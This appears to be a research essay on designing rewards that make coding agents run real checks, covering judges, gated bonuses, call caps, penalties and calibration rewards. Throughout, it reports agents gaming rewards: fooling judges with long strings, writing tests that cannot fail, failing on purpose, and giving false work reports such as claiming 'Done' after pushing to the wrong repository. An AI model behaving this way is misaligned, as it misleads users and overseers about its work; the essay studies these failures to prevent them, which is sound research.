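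Judges can also fail for reasons unrelated to the criteria. During training on Gaia2, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, an agent learned to overwhelm its judge with complex strings, and the developers had to revise the judge. A coding agent could similarly write a test file so long that the judge fails to track what the assertions compare.

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed verifier is enough. One reason is that a judge's accuracy depends on the attempts it sees. Suppose a judge misses 5% of empty tests, and most of those contain a precise value that the agent copied from its own faulty output. Such tests may be rare at first, but they earn more reward than other empty tests, so training makes them more common. The judge's error rate then rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

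So a judge that scores well on a sample of runs from before training may not stay reliable throughout training. It may still avoid failing badly if the agent never finds its blind spots, or if running real tests earns so much more outcome reward that the agent has little reason to exploit them.

### Making the judge harder to fool

A trainer can replace some of the judge's predictions with facts. Orchard's judge guesses whether the agent's tests would catch a wrong patch, but the trainer already has the old code and the reference patch and could run the tests on both:

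- A test that expects 5 March for "05/03/2026" fails on the old code and passes on the reference patch, as it should.
- A test that accepts any date passes on both, so it can't detect the reported bug.
- A test that expects 3 May passes on the old code and fails on the reference patch, so its expected value is wrong.

An agent can't change these results with a persuasive explanation. This method would suit the discriminativeness criterion well because it would expose an empty test that the judge had mistaken for a precise one.

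It wouldn't cover every check. A good regression test should pass on both versions, so the trainer has to know which tests the agent meant as reproductions of the bug. Some tests would fail on the reference because they call a function that exists only in the agent's patch. A test may also catch the original bug but miss a new mistake in the agent's patch. To test for this, the trainer could also run the tests on wrong patches from other attempts at the same task, which are likely to contain the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

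The trainer can also update the judge during training. People or programs could periodically check the highest-scoring runs for empty tests and use what they find to revise the judge's instructions or train a new judge. Group-relative training makes this easier because it only compares attempts at the same task, so the trainer can change judges between updates as long as the same judge scores a whole group. But scores from before and after a change aren't comparable, so the trainer would need a separate, fixed measure to see whether the agent's checks are improving.

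Known outcomes can help train such a judge. Peng and colleagues trained a small model on attempts from 20 earlier experiments to predict from the record of an attempt whether its patch would pass. They used it to choose the best of six attempts by the agent trained with process reward, which raised the solve rate from 69.7% to 73.0%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 82.4%. The small model's training data included no attempts from this agent, so some of what it learned about good work carried over to a new agent.

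This model wasn't used as a training reward, so the agent had no chance to learn the model's weaknesses. Outcomes also measure the quality of checks only indirectly. A model that predicts success may rely on signs of an easy task or a simple patch and give little weight to the tests.

These methods make a rubric less likely to reward checks that only look good, but they require more computation and regular audits. How well they work depends on what the trainer can run. If a bug has a reference patch, the trainer can replace much of the judge's work by using the patch to test the agent's tests. The trainer still has to rely mostly on a judge's opinion when the agent is checking a web page or a long written review.

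## Do success conditions, caps and costs stop the gaming?

A trainer can also keep a simple reward for checking and attach conditions to it. The trainer might give the reward only when the patch passes, limit the number of checks, reduce the reward for unnecessary ones, or reward only checks whose results the agent used. Most of these conditions are easier to apply than a rubric, but they still leave ways to earn reward with empty checks.

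### Paying only when the patch passes

Gating makes the bonus depend on success. Let r be 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails, and let k be 1 if the agent ran a check and 0 if it didn't. With a gated bonus b, the attempt earns

r + b·r·k

In the earlier model, a real check adds v to the chance of passing and costs c_r, while an empty check costs c_e. Let p be the chance of passing without a check. Compared with not checking, the agent now gains:

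- real check: v + b(p + v) − c_r
- empty check: bp − c_e

The difference between the two is v(1 + b) − (c_r − c_e). With an ungated bonus it was v − (c_r − c_e), so gating adds bv to the real check's advantage. The table uses the same values as before (c_r = 0.05, c_e = 0.01 and b = 0.10), with p = 0.5.

| v | Real check, ungated | Empty check, ungated | Real check, gated | Empty check, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
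| 0.08 | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.088 | +0.04 |
| 0.045 | +0.095 | +0.09 | +0.0495 | +0.04 |
| 0.02 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.022 | +0.04 |

The agent makes the same choice in every row with or without the gate. Gating lowers the v at which a real check beats an empty one only slightly, from 0.04 to about 0.036. The bonus would have to be larger than the reward for passing to make the real check the better choice at v = 0.02.

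Gating does prevent an agent from collecting bonuses instead of solving the task. The controllers in the student project could earn reward without ever finishing, and a gate would have reduced that reward to zero. But an agent can still collect bonuses on the way to a solution. If each test run after an edit earns 0.1, an agent that makes five pointless edits, tests after each one and then submits a working patch earns 1.5.

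Gating also gives no reward for good work in failed attempts, and rewarding that work was one reason for using process reward. At a pass rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no passing attempt, so no attempt in those groups can earn a gated bonus. An agent that wrote a good test for the date bug, saw it fail and couldn't find the fix gets the same reward as one that submitted a wrong guess.

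When every attempt passes, the gate has no effect. If half of those attempts include a check, dividing by the standard deviation still turns the bonus into advantages of +1 and −1. A trainer could avoid this by computing advantages from outcome reward alone, then multiplying the positive ones by a weight, such as 1.1 for attempts with a check. If every attempt in a group passes, the advantages are all zero and the weight doesn't change them. If half pass and half fail, a passing attempt gets +1.1 with a check and +1.0 without one, so an empty check would still be rewarded slightly.

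### Paying only when an earlier step was right

A reward can also depend on a condition other than success. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, trained a model to call tools with a reward that credits each part of a call only if the earlier parts are right. For each call in the reference answer, the model earns 0.4 for choosing the right tool, another 0.3 if the argument names are also right, and another 0.3 if the values are right too. If it chooses the wrong tool, it earns nothing, even if its arguments match.

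On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.19% with this reward. It scored 65.33% with an earlier reward that adds up the parts separately, and 64.82% with an all-or-nothing reward. The rewards may differ in more than the gate, so the gate may not account for the whole gain.

A similar reward for tests could use the old code and the reference patch. The agent might earn 0.4 if its test fails on the old code, another 0.3 if the test also passes on the reference patch, and the last 0.3 if the agent's own patch then passes it. A test that accepts any date would earn nothing, and a good test would earn 0.7 even if the agent never fixed the bug. This scheme avoids two weaknesses of gating on success, but it works only where the trainer has a reference patch.

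However, the formula that Liu and colleagues use doesn't penalize extra calls. It matches each required call with the best call the model made and ignores the rest, so a model could make many calls to raise the chance that some match. The chemistry model did this when its reward had no precision term. Similarly, a coding agent could write 20 tests and earn full credit from one of them.

### Bonuses for correct answers that used a tool

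Two studies of models that answer questions about images tested a bonus for using a tool, given only when the model succeeded. The tool crops and enlarges part of the image, which resembles checking because it lets the model look more closely before it answers.

*Diversity Over Frequency* takes its bonus from DeepEyes, an earlier image agent. A correct answer earns 1, plus a fixed bonus if the agent cropped the image at least once. The researchers started from Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already crop images, and trained it for up to 100 steps on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in space. They tested it on 3DSRBench, which has similar questions, and on CV-Bench-3D, which covers depth and distance.

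| Training | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D | Attempts with a crop, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 77.6% | – |
| Outcome reward | 59.2% | 76.7% | 20% to 2% |
| Outcome reward, cropping banned | 58.1% | – | 0% |
| Outcome reward and gated bonus | 59.9% | 74.5% | 20% to 100% |
| Outcome reward and entropy term | 62.9% | 78.8% | 20% to 3% |

The bonus made the model crop in every attempt, but accuracy on 3DSRBench was only 0.7 points higher than with outcome reward alone. That gain is uncertain because a judge model labels which option each answer supports. In samples of 128 answers, the judge's labels differed from those of human reviewers on 2.3% of answers from the model trained on outcome reward and 6.25% from the model trained with the bonus. On CV-Bench-3D, the model trained with the bonus scored 3.1 points lower than before training.

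The extra crops also added little variety and mostly covered the same places again. After 40 steps, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the model without it, but its crops overlapped each other about as much. The average overlap was 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without it, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Normalisation may help explain why cropping reached 100%. The training method discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. A bonus can bring back groups in which every answer is right, and in those groups only the crop affects the reward.

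The entropy term in the last row rewards the model for keeping its output less predictable. It raised accuracy the most, even though cropping almost disappeared. Using the term for only the first 60 steps gave 62.5%, nearly the full gain. With cropping banned, the same term gave 57.8%, so the model seems to have benefited from trying the tool early in training. For an agent that rarely makes real checks, encouraging variety might work better than a bonus for checking, though these experiments don't show this for coding agents.

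*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* helps explain why a gated bonus adds so little. It separates the effect of tool calls into two parts:

- call gain: the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it
- call harm: the share that the model gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it

The researchers compared outcome reward alone with outcome reward plus a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not previously been trained in cropping, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool much more often, both on questions it could answer without it and on those it couldn't, so gain and harm both rose. When it called the tool on a question it would otherwise get wrong, its chance of correcting the answer improved only modestly. The bonus made little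 difference to Qwen3-VL.

The study gives exact figures only for outcome reward, but they show how more calls can both correct and spoil more answers. After training, Qwen2.5-VL answered about 63.4% of questions correctly without the tool. Its calls corrected 13.2% of the answers it would have got wrong and spoiled 4.4% of those it would have got right. If these rates held for every question, calling the tool every time would correct about 4.9% of all answers and spoil about 2.8%. For a model that was right on 80% of questions without the tool, the same rates would correct 2.6% and spoil 3.5%. The two effects would cancel out at an accuracy of about 75% without the tool, but a gated bonus encourages calls both above and below that level.

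It was still reasonable to want more tool calls. The researchers reviewed 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly without calling the tool, and judged that the model should have called it on 82. In another 99 questions, the model called the tool and still failed. It had cropped the wrong area in 52 of these and misread a good crop in 37. A bonus for calling the tool could help with missed calls, but it doesn't teach the model where to crop or how to read the result.

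The study suggests rewarding calls that correct an otherwise wrong answer and penalising those that spoil a right one. For a coding agent, a trainer could compare the candidate with the finished patch, but the agent might then write a worse candidate on purpose, as Ding and colleagues' model did with its first answers. Comparing the finished patch with separate attempts in which the agent can't run checks would make this harder, because a mistake planted in the rewarded attempt wouldn't lower the baseline.

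### Limiting the number of checks

A cap limits how much an agent can gain by repeating a rewarded action. *Synthesize and Reward* uses a soft cap on tool calls. If the reference solution needs n calls, the budget B and the penalty are

B = n + ⌈βn⌉

penalty = α · max(0, calls − B) / B

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With α and β both set to 0.5, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so each call beyond the sixth costs 0.15 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.0125. Completing one more of four required steps earns 0.125 from the coverage part of the reward. Leaving out the other parts, an extra call is therefore worth making if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step.

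The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B without the penalty, and again with a budget that allowed no extra calls. The three benchmarks cover function calls over several turns, customer-service conversations and general tool use.

| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

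The paper's summary attributes the nine-point loss mentioned earlier to removing the penalty. But in the paper's table, that loss comes from removing the slack, while removing the penalty causes a total loss of about six points.

On two of the three benchmarks, a tight budget was worse than no penalty, probably because agents sometimes need extra calls to find information. But the evidence is weak. Removing the slack lowered the BFCL score by 6.6 points, and the same model's score fell by almost as much, 6.4 points, when a different model wrote the training conversations. The paper treats those latter results as within noise.

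A budget for checks is harder to set because trainers rarely know how many a task needs. One agent may fix the date bug on its first edit, while another needs three rounds of testing and repair. A trainer could base the budget on earlier successful runs, but hard tasks have few of those. Any budget with slack also leaves room for empty checks. With two spare calls, an agent could print "ok" twice and collect two verification bonuses without penalty.

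Reducing a bonus as the behaviour becomes more common may not work either. *Diversity Over Frequency* also tested a curiosity bonus that shrinks as the model uses the tool in more of its attempts, reaching zero at a chosen rate of use. The model was also penalised for making too many calls in one attempt. It still came to use the tool in nearly every attempt within 20 training steps. A bonus that has fallen to zero doesn't discourage further use. Accuracy again improved only slightly.

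### Subtracting reward for unnecessary calls

A penalty for tool calls can remove unnecessary ones even when the agent was never rewarded for making them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually needed Python. In one run, they put a meaningless label resembling a web index entry in front of every factual question. They rewarded the model only for correct answers.

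The model learned to associate the label with searching. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it searched on 40.1% of problems with the label and 0.9% of the same problems without it. With a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, the effect largely disappeared if no more than 70% of the examples with the cue needed a search. Labels that suggested programming produced much less unnecessary use of Python, perhaps because the model made little progress on the mathematics problems in training.

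To stop the searches, they had GPT-5 Nano judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call that wasn't. Necessary calls earned no bonus, so extra calls could not earn reward. Searches on the labelled GSM8K problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Each version was trained only once, for 30 steps, but the drop in searches was large and also appeared with two other cues.

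Yang and colleagues report the penalised model's results only on mathematics problems, where searching was useless. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would look equally good on these problems. To rule this out, they would also need to report how often the penalised model searched on factual questions and how many it still answered correctly.

The judge's definition of a necessary call is a problem for checking. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and the instructions list double-checking as unnecessary. A competent programmer could fix the date bug without running a test, so even a good test could lose the agent 0.5. Two such penalties would cancel the whole reward for a working patch.

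On the terminal tasks that Luo and colleagues replayed, a real check raised the chance of success by about 0.20. With a penalty of 0.5, and ignoring other costs, checking would be worthwhile only if the judge penalised fewer than 40% of real checks (0.20 / 0.5). On easy tasks, where a check added about 0.006, that limit would fall to about 1.2%.

A better definition would depend on whether the check had a reasonable chance of finding a mistake when the agent ran it. That is harder to judge than whether a mathematics problem needs a web search. Yang and colleagues' judge receives only the question, the tool and its input, so it doesn't have the patch or the agent's earlier test results. A judge that does receive the test's result may be biased toward calling every passing test unnecessary, even though the test could have failed.

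An agent can also avoid the penalty by making no calls, as S1-VL did when fewer tool calls earned a higher reward. A safer penalty would apply only to clear waste, such as rerunning a test when nothing has changed. The agent would lose little by skipping those calls, but it could avoid the penalty by making small changes to the test or the code before rerunning the test.

### Paying for evidence that the agent used

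The remaining approach is to reward a tool call only if its result influenced what the agent did next. *Proof-of-Use* applies this to research agents, which search the web and other sources before answering a question. It defines tool-call hacking as getting high reward for correct answers and properly formatted calls without basing the reasoning on what the tools return. An agent may overuse one tool, or it may search and then answer from memory, in which case meaningful changes to the search results would not change the answer.

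The method gives every piece of retrieved text an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must declare whether the result was helpful and, if it was, cite the relevant identifiers. The citation reward for a step is +1 if the format is right, the cited identifiers exist and the citations match the declaration, and −1 otherwise. The trainer averages this reward over the steps that follow tool calls. An agent that answers without using a tool gets zero.

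On its own, this reward is still easy to collect. An agent can make a pointless search, declare it unhelpful, cite nothing and get the full +1. It can also cite any text the search returned. Averaging keeps the agent from earning more by repeating pointless searches, but a single one still earns more than a direct answer.

Another reward tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. After the agent calls a result helpful, the trainer makes the supporting text worse and measures the agent's probability of calling it helpful again. If the probability was q before the change and q′ after, the reward is q − q′. An agent whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20 earns 0.70, while one that would call almost anything helpful might drop only to 0.88 and earn 0.02.

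An agent could still judge the evidence correctly and then answer from memory. *Proof-of-Use* therefore also rewards final answers that are consistent with the retrieved evidence, but a remembered answer can agree with evidence the agent never used. As training proceeds, the method shifts weight from these process rewards to the correctness of the answer.

The researchers report strong performance across several datasets and less tool-call hacking. In their training curves, an earlier agent called DeepResearcher settles on fewer and fewer tools, while their own agent keeps using a mix. This suggests that their agent doesn't overuse one tool, but an agent could use various tools and still ignore their results.

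### What this would require for tests

*Proof-of-Use* leaves out coding tools on the grounds that their effects and failures are usually visible. This is true when a program's output is the answer, but less true of tests, because an agent can run a test, print the result and submit the same patch regardless.

A reward for using test results would need to measure whether the tests can detect mistakes and whether the agent responds to the results. For the first, the trainer could run the tests on several broken versions of the code and record the share they catch, d. The tests should also pass on a correct version, because tests that always fail would otherwise score well. For the second, let u be the chance that the agent submits its current patch after a pass, minus the chance that it submits the same patch after a failure. The score d × u is high only when the tests can find mistakes and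 the agent acts on the results. Here are three of the earlier runs, with made-up numbers.

| Run | Detects mistakes (d) | Responds to result (u) | Score (d × u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real check | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Test that cannot fail | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| Failing test ignored | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With this score, a careful agent with a correct patch still gets credit for a test that would have caught a mistake, whereas a reward for catching errors requires the agent to make one first.

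Measuring u takes more work. It would be better to copy the environment, put a real mistake in the code and let the agent's own test fail than to change the displayed result. If the trainer only changed the display from a pass to a failure, the agent might rerun the test, see it pass and learn to distrust failures. Some failures should also be unrelated to the patch, so that the agent doesn't learn to change working code whenever a test fails. With eight attempts per task and four continuations for each result, the trainer would have to run 64 extra partial attempts.

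A version that takes less compute would measure a single probability, as *Proof-of-Use* does. After the test, the trainer could ask the agent how likely its patch is to work and compare the answers after a pass and after a failure. But the agent could learn to change its answer and submit the same patch anyway, so the trainer would still need to run some full continuations to check that the stated probability affects what the agent does.

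## Does rewarding only an accurate final claim make an agent check?

When an agent is rewarded for an accurate final claim and not for testing, a test helps it only by making that claim more accurate. A test that expects a specific date, such as 5 March, can do this, but one that accepts any date can't. In theory, then, the agent has a reason to run real checks and no reason to run empty ones, as long as the trainer also rewards working code. There is much less evidence that this happens in practice, because most of the experiments used models that couldn't run tests or look anything up.

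### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent's patch for the date bug has a 60% chance of being right. The agent could run a test that catches 60% of wrong patches but also flags 10% of right ones. Assume for now that it has to submit the patch whatever the result.

If the final claim is a yes or no, the trainer can give 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Without the test, the agent does best by always claiming success, which is right 60% of the time. With the test, it claims success after a pass and failure after a flag. Out of 100 patches, it correctly judges 54 that work and 24 that don't, or 78%, so the test raises its expected reward by 0.18.

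Under this reward, an agent gains from a check only if the result could change its claim. Suppose 90% of patches are right, and a test flags nine right patches for every six wrong ones. A flagged patch still has a 60% chance of being right, so the agent should claim success whatever the test finds and has no reason to run it.

A claim in the form of a probability can reflect weaker evidence. The usual way to score one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If the agent states a probability q that its patch works, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, then

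loss = (q − y)²

A claim of 80% loses 0.04 if the patch works and 0.64 if it doesn't. The trainer subtracts this loss from the reward.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent expects the best score when it states the probability it actually believes. If that probability is p and the agent states q, its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's claim doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the agent does best by stating q = p. Not every sensible-looking formula has this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between q and y, an agent that believed 60% would do best by stating 100%.

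An honest agent therefore expects to lose p(1 − p), which is largest when it is least sure. Without a test, the agent loses 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on average. If the test passes, which happens 70% of the time, the chance that the patch is right rises to about 77%. If the test flags the patch, the chance falls to 20%. The expected loss becomes

0.7 × 0.771 × 0.229 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.171

The test saves about 0.07, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. Better tests save more. Every test in the table flags 10% of correct patches, except the one that accepts any date.

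| Test | Best claim after a pass | Best claim after a flag | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any date | 60% | never flags | 0.240 | 0 |
| Catches 30% of wrong patches | 66% | 33% | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Catches 60% | 77% | 20% | 0.171 | 0.069 |
| Catches 90% | 93% | 14% | 0.089 | 0.151 |

Running a test that fails also doesn't reduce the agent's loss if the agent ignores the result, because its claim stays the same. A larger verification bonus makes real and empty checks more attractive by the same amount. Doubling the weight of the Brier loss instead doubles how much a real check reduces the loss, while an empty check still doesn't reduce it.

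At the average rates that Luo and colleagues measured in terminal agents, where 32% of candidates were right, a check would save about 0.05. The saving is small when the agent can already be nearly sure of the result. With the 60% test, it falls from about 0.07 when 60% of patches are right to 0.016 when 90% are right and 0.001 when 98% are right. An agent that seldom makes mistakes therefore has little reason to check for them, as is also the case under outcome reward.

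### Failing on purpose

So far the agent had to submit the patch it had. If it can repair the patch, rewarding only the accuracy of its claim can discourage it from doing so. After a flag, the patch has a 20% chance of being right and the agent expects to lose 0.16. A repair that raises the chance to 60% also raises the expected loss to 0.24. The agent would lose nothing if it deleted the function and said, accurately, that the patch had no chance of working.

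Outcome reward can remove this incentive if it is large enough. Let λ be the reward for a passing patch. An honest agent with a chance p of passing then expects

λp − p(1 − p)

while an agent that fails on purpose and says so gets 0. Honest work is better only if λ is larger than 1 − p. With λ = 0.5, an agent with a 30% chance of passing expects 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06, so it does better by failing on purpose. With λ = 1 the formula simplifies to p², which is never below zero and always rises as the patch gets better.

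Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward with λ = 1 in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They also prove a general version of the result. Let S(p, 1) be the loss from stating p when the work is right, and S(p, 0) the loss when it is wrong. For a proper scoring rule, a better chance of success never lowers the expected reward if and only if

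S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, does not meet the condition. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the left side is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Even if passing were worth 5, an agent with a 1% chance of passing would expect to gain 0.050 from passing and lose 0.056 on its claim, so it would do slightly better by failing on purpose.

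To meet the condition, a trainer who doubles the weight of the Brier loss to encourage more checking must also make passing worth at least 2.

Setting λ to exactly 1 is also borderline, because a right answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which applies these rewards to agents that use tools, warns that this tie may make learning sensitive to the mix of training data. Its alternative reward gives at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. Raising λ to 2 in the formula above would give the same limits.

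A larger λ also helps on hard tasks. With λ = 1, an agent that raises its chance of passing from zero to 10% gains only 0.01, compared with 0.10 under outcome reward alone. With λ = 2 it gains 0.11.

Some models do game rewards of this general kind. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a broader family of rewards that combine correctness and confidence, and reports what it calls confidence reward hacking on practical datasets. It adds that Damani and colleagues had tried rewards that could be hacked this way but had not shown concrete evidence of it happening.

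When the weights are right, the two rewards work well together. Suppose the agent runs the 60% test and repairs the flagged patches, raising their chance of being right from 20% to 60%. With λ = 1, its expected reward rises from 0.36 to about 0.52. About 0.12 of the gain comes from more patches passing and the remaining 0.045 from more accurate claims.

### Hedged and missing claims

An agent that has to answer one fixed question with a number can't give a vague answer, but it could leave the number out. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), in which agents state their chance of eventual success at every step, treats a missing answer as 50%. This is a good default under the Brier score, because an answer of 50% always loses 0.25 and an honest answer never has a higher expected loss.

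Users mostly read reports, though, and those contain many claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The sessions came from public repositories whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

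They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes after a real check that didn't cover what the agent claimed. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In another, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a simulated client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

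If a trainer penalised every false statement in a report, an agent could avoid the penalty by reporting nothing. Yang, He and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places when it had missed one. An accurate correction would list the places that now have the tooltip and point out the missing one. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know what the agent had done. Rewarding every true statement instead would encourage agents to pad their reports with trivial ones.

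Yang, He and colleagues suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is faithful, and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the faithful one should score well as a report. They also built a detector that compares each claim with the record of the work. It found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. An agent could learn to make the kinds of unfaithful claims this detector misses, which are about one in eight.

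### The trainer has to know the truth

Hidden tests don't cover everything, so the reward depends on whether the agent correctly predicts the test results. Suppose the agent tries its date function on "05-03-2026" and gets the wrong date, but the hidden tests use only slashes and the patch passes them. If the agent honestly gives its patch a 5% chance of being right, it loses 0.90. An agent that never tried hyphens and states 95% loses 0.0025.

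The more careful agent gets the lower reward because its check found a mistake that the grader missed. Over many tasks, training would favour agents that predict the grader's verdict and ignore anything they know it won't test. Trainers can reduce the problem with better hidden tests, or by asking the agent whether the patch will pass the project's tests. The second option is fair because the agent is graded on the question it was asked, but users want to know whether the patch works, which passing the tests doesn't guarantee.

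The problem is much worse if the trainer doesn't verify claims at all. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models an agent that chooses how much effort to make and then reports success or failure. If nobody verifies the report, any bonus for reporting success makes it best for the agent to report success every time. The bonus also gives it no reason to work harder, since the report earns the same either way. Under a claim-accuracy reward, by contrast, a true report of failure earns as much as a true report of success. But a grader who reads only the agent's report and prefers good news in effect gives a bonus for reporting success.

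In Su's model, verifying claims in several independent ways can reduce the number of false claims that get through. If each of two methods catches 70% of false claims, a false claim escapes both with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Su gives this product as an upper limit on the share of claimed successes that are false, but the share can exceed it if the agent keeps making false claims. If an agent fails 90% of its tasks and always claims success, about eight false claims and ten true ones per 100 tasks would pass both methods, so about 45% of its accepted claims would be false. The two methods may also miss the same mistakes, as when one agent writes both the patch and the tests.

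### What an agent may learn before it learns to check

Agents often start out overconfident, and the easiest way for them to reduce their loss is to lower their stated confidence. An agent that always states 95% when its patches are right 60% of the time has an average loss of about 0.36. If it learns to state 60% every time, its loss falls to 0.24 without running any tests. Running the 60% test lowers the loss by another 0.07, but only if the agent learns both to run it and to adjust its claim to the result.

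The signal for this second lesson is noisy. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task include the test, and the agent already states the right probabilities. The tested attempts have a lower average loss than the untested ones in about 74% of such groups. Adding outcome reward makes the comparison noisier, because the difference in reward between passing and failing is much larger than 0.07.

The reward also doesn't show what was wrong with a check. If an agent tests only that the function returns a date, claims 90% confidence and turns out to be wrong, it gets a low reward that doesn't identify the weak assertion. Training therefore has to find better tests by trial and error. If no attempt in a group contains a good test, training on that group can't teach the agent to write one.

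*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* asks the agent for a probability at every step, which gives the trainer more information. A large change in confidence after a test might show that the agent found the result informative. But the trainer still learns only at the end of the run whether the agent succeeded, and the agent might have changed its confidence for a bad reason.

### Better confidence without specific checking

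Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and compared it with the same model trained on outcome reward alone. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes how the answer might be wrong and then states its confidence. It has no tools, so it can reconsider its answer but can't gather new evidence.

Damani and colleagues trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured after grouping answers by confidence.

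| Test questions and training | Accuracy | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, outcome reward | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

RLCR made the models' claims much more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers, but the improvement generalised only partly. On six other datasets, the model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, which is well below the 0.46 of the model trained on outcome reward but still high.

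The model could get most of this fall in Brier loss, from 0.37 to 0.21, by lowering its confidence to match its overall accuracy, without judging individual answers. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence has a loss of 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235. The remaining drop of about 0.025 reflects some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The written analyses also suggest that the reward didn't teach the model to check carefully. In mathematics, Damani and colleagues found that the analyses stayed generic and seldom mentioned specific steps in the solution, even though the model's confidence became much more accurate. To make the analyses more specific, they first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and then applied RLCR. The Brier loss on mathematics fell further, to 0.14, but the model's accuracy on other kinds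 of questions dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Even a generic analysis can help. When Damani and colleagues had the HotpotQA model skip the analysis at test time, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on outcome reward to write an analysis lowered its error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. However, the HotpotQA model wrote its analyses because the prompt asked for them and a separate format reward required them, not because they helped.

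### Rewarding honest assessments of proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a claim-accuracy reward to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. They had noticed that when the model wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

In training, the model writes a proof, lists any problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier, another trained model, gives its own score s. If s′ is the model's own score and m is a rating from 0 to 1 of how sound its analysis is, the reward is

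0.76s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

provided that the response has the right format. With a sound analysis, the possible rewards for complete and fatally flawed proofs are:

| Proof | Model calls it complete | Model calls it flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The model receives a reward of 0.24 for being honest about a flawed proof and 0.76 for a complete proof, even one it underrates, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose.

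Shao and colleagues added the rating m because accurate scores didn't guarantee real analysis. They first trained the verifier only to match human experts' scores. They saw that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof with an empty check, giving the right low score but citing invented problems instead of the actual flaw.

They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The same model gave these ratings and supplied the reward, so the increase could partly reflect the verifier learning to write what that model rates highly. But the loophole is good evidence that a reward for accurate verdicts may need to be combined with a check of the reasoning.

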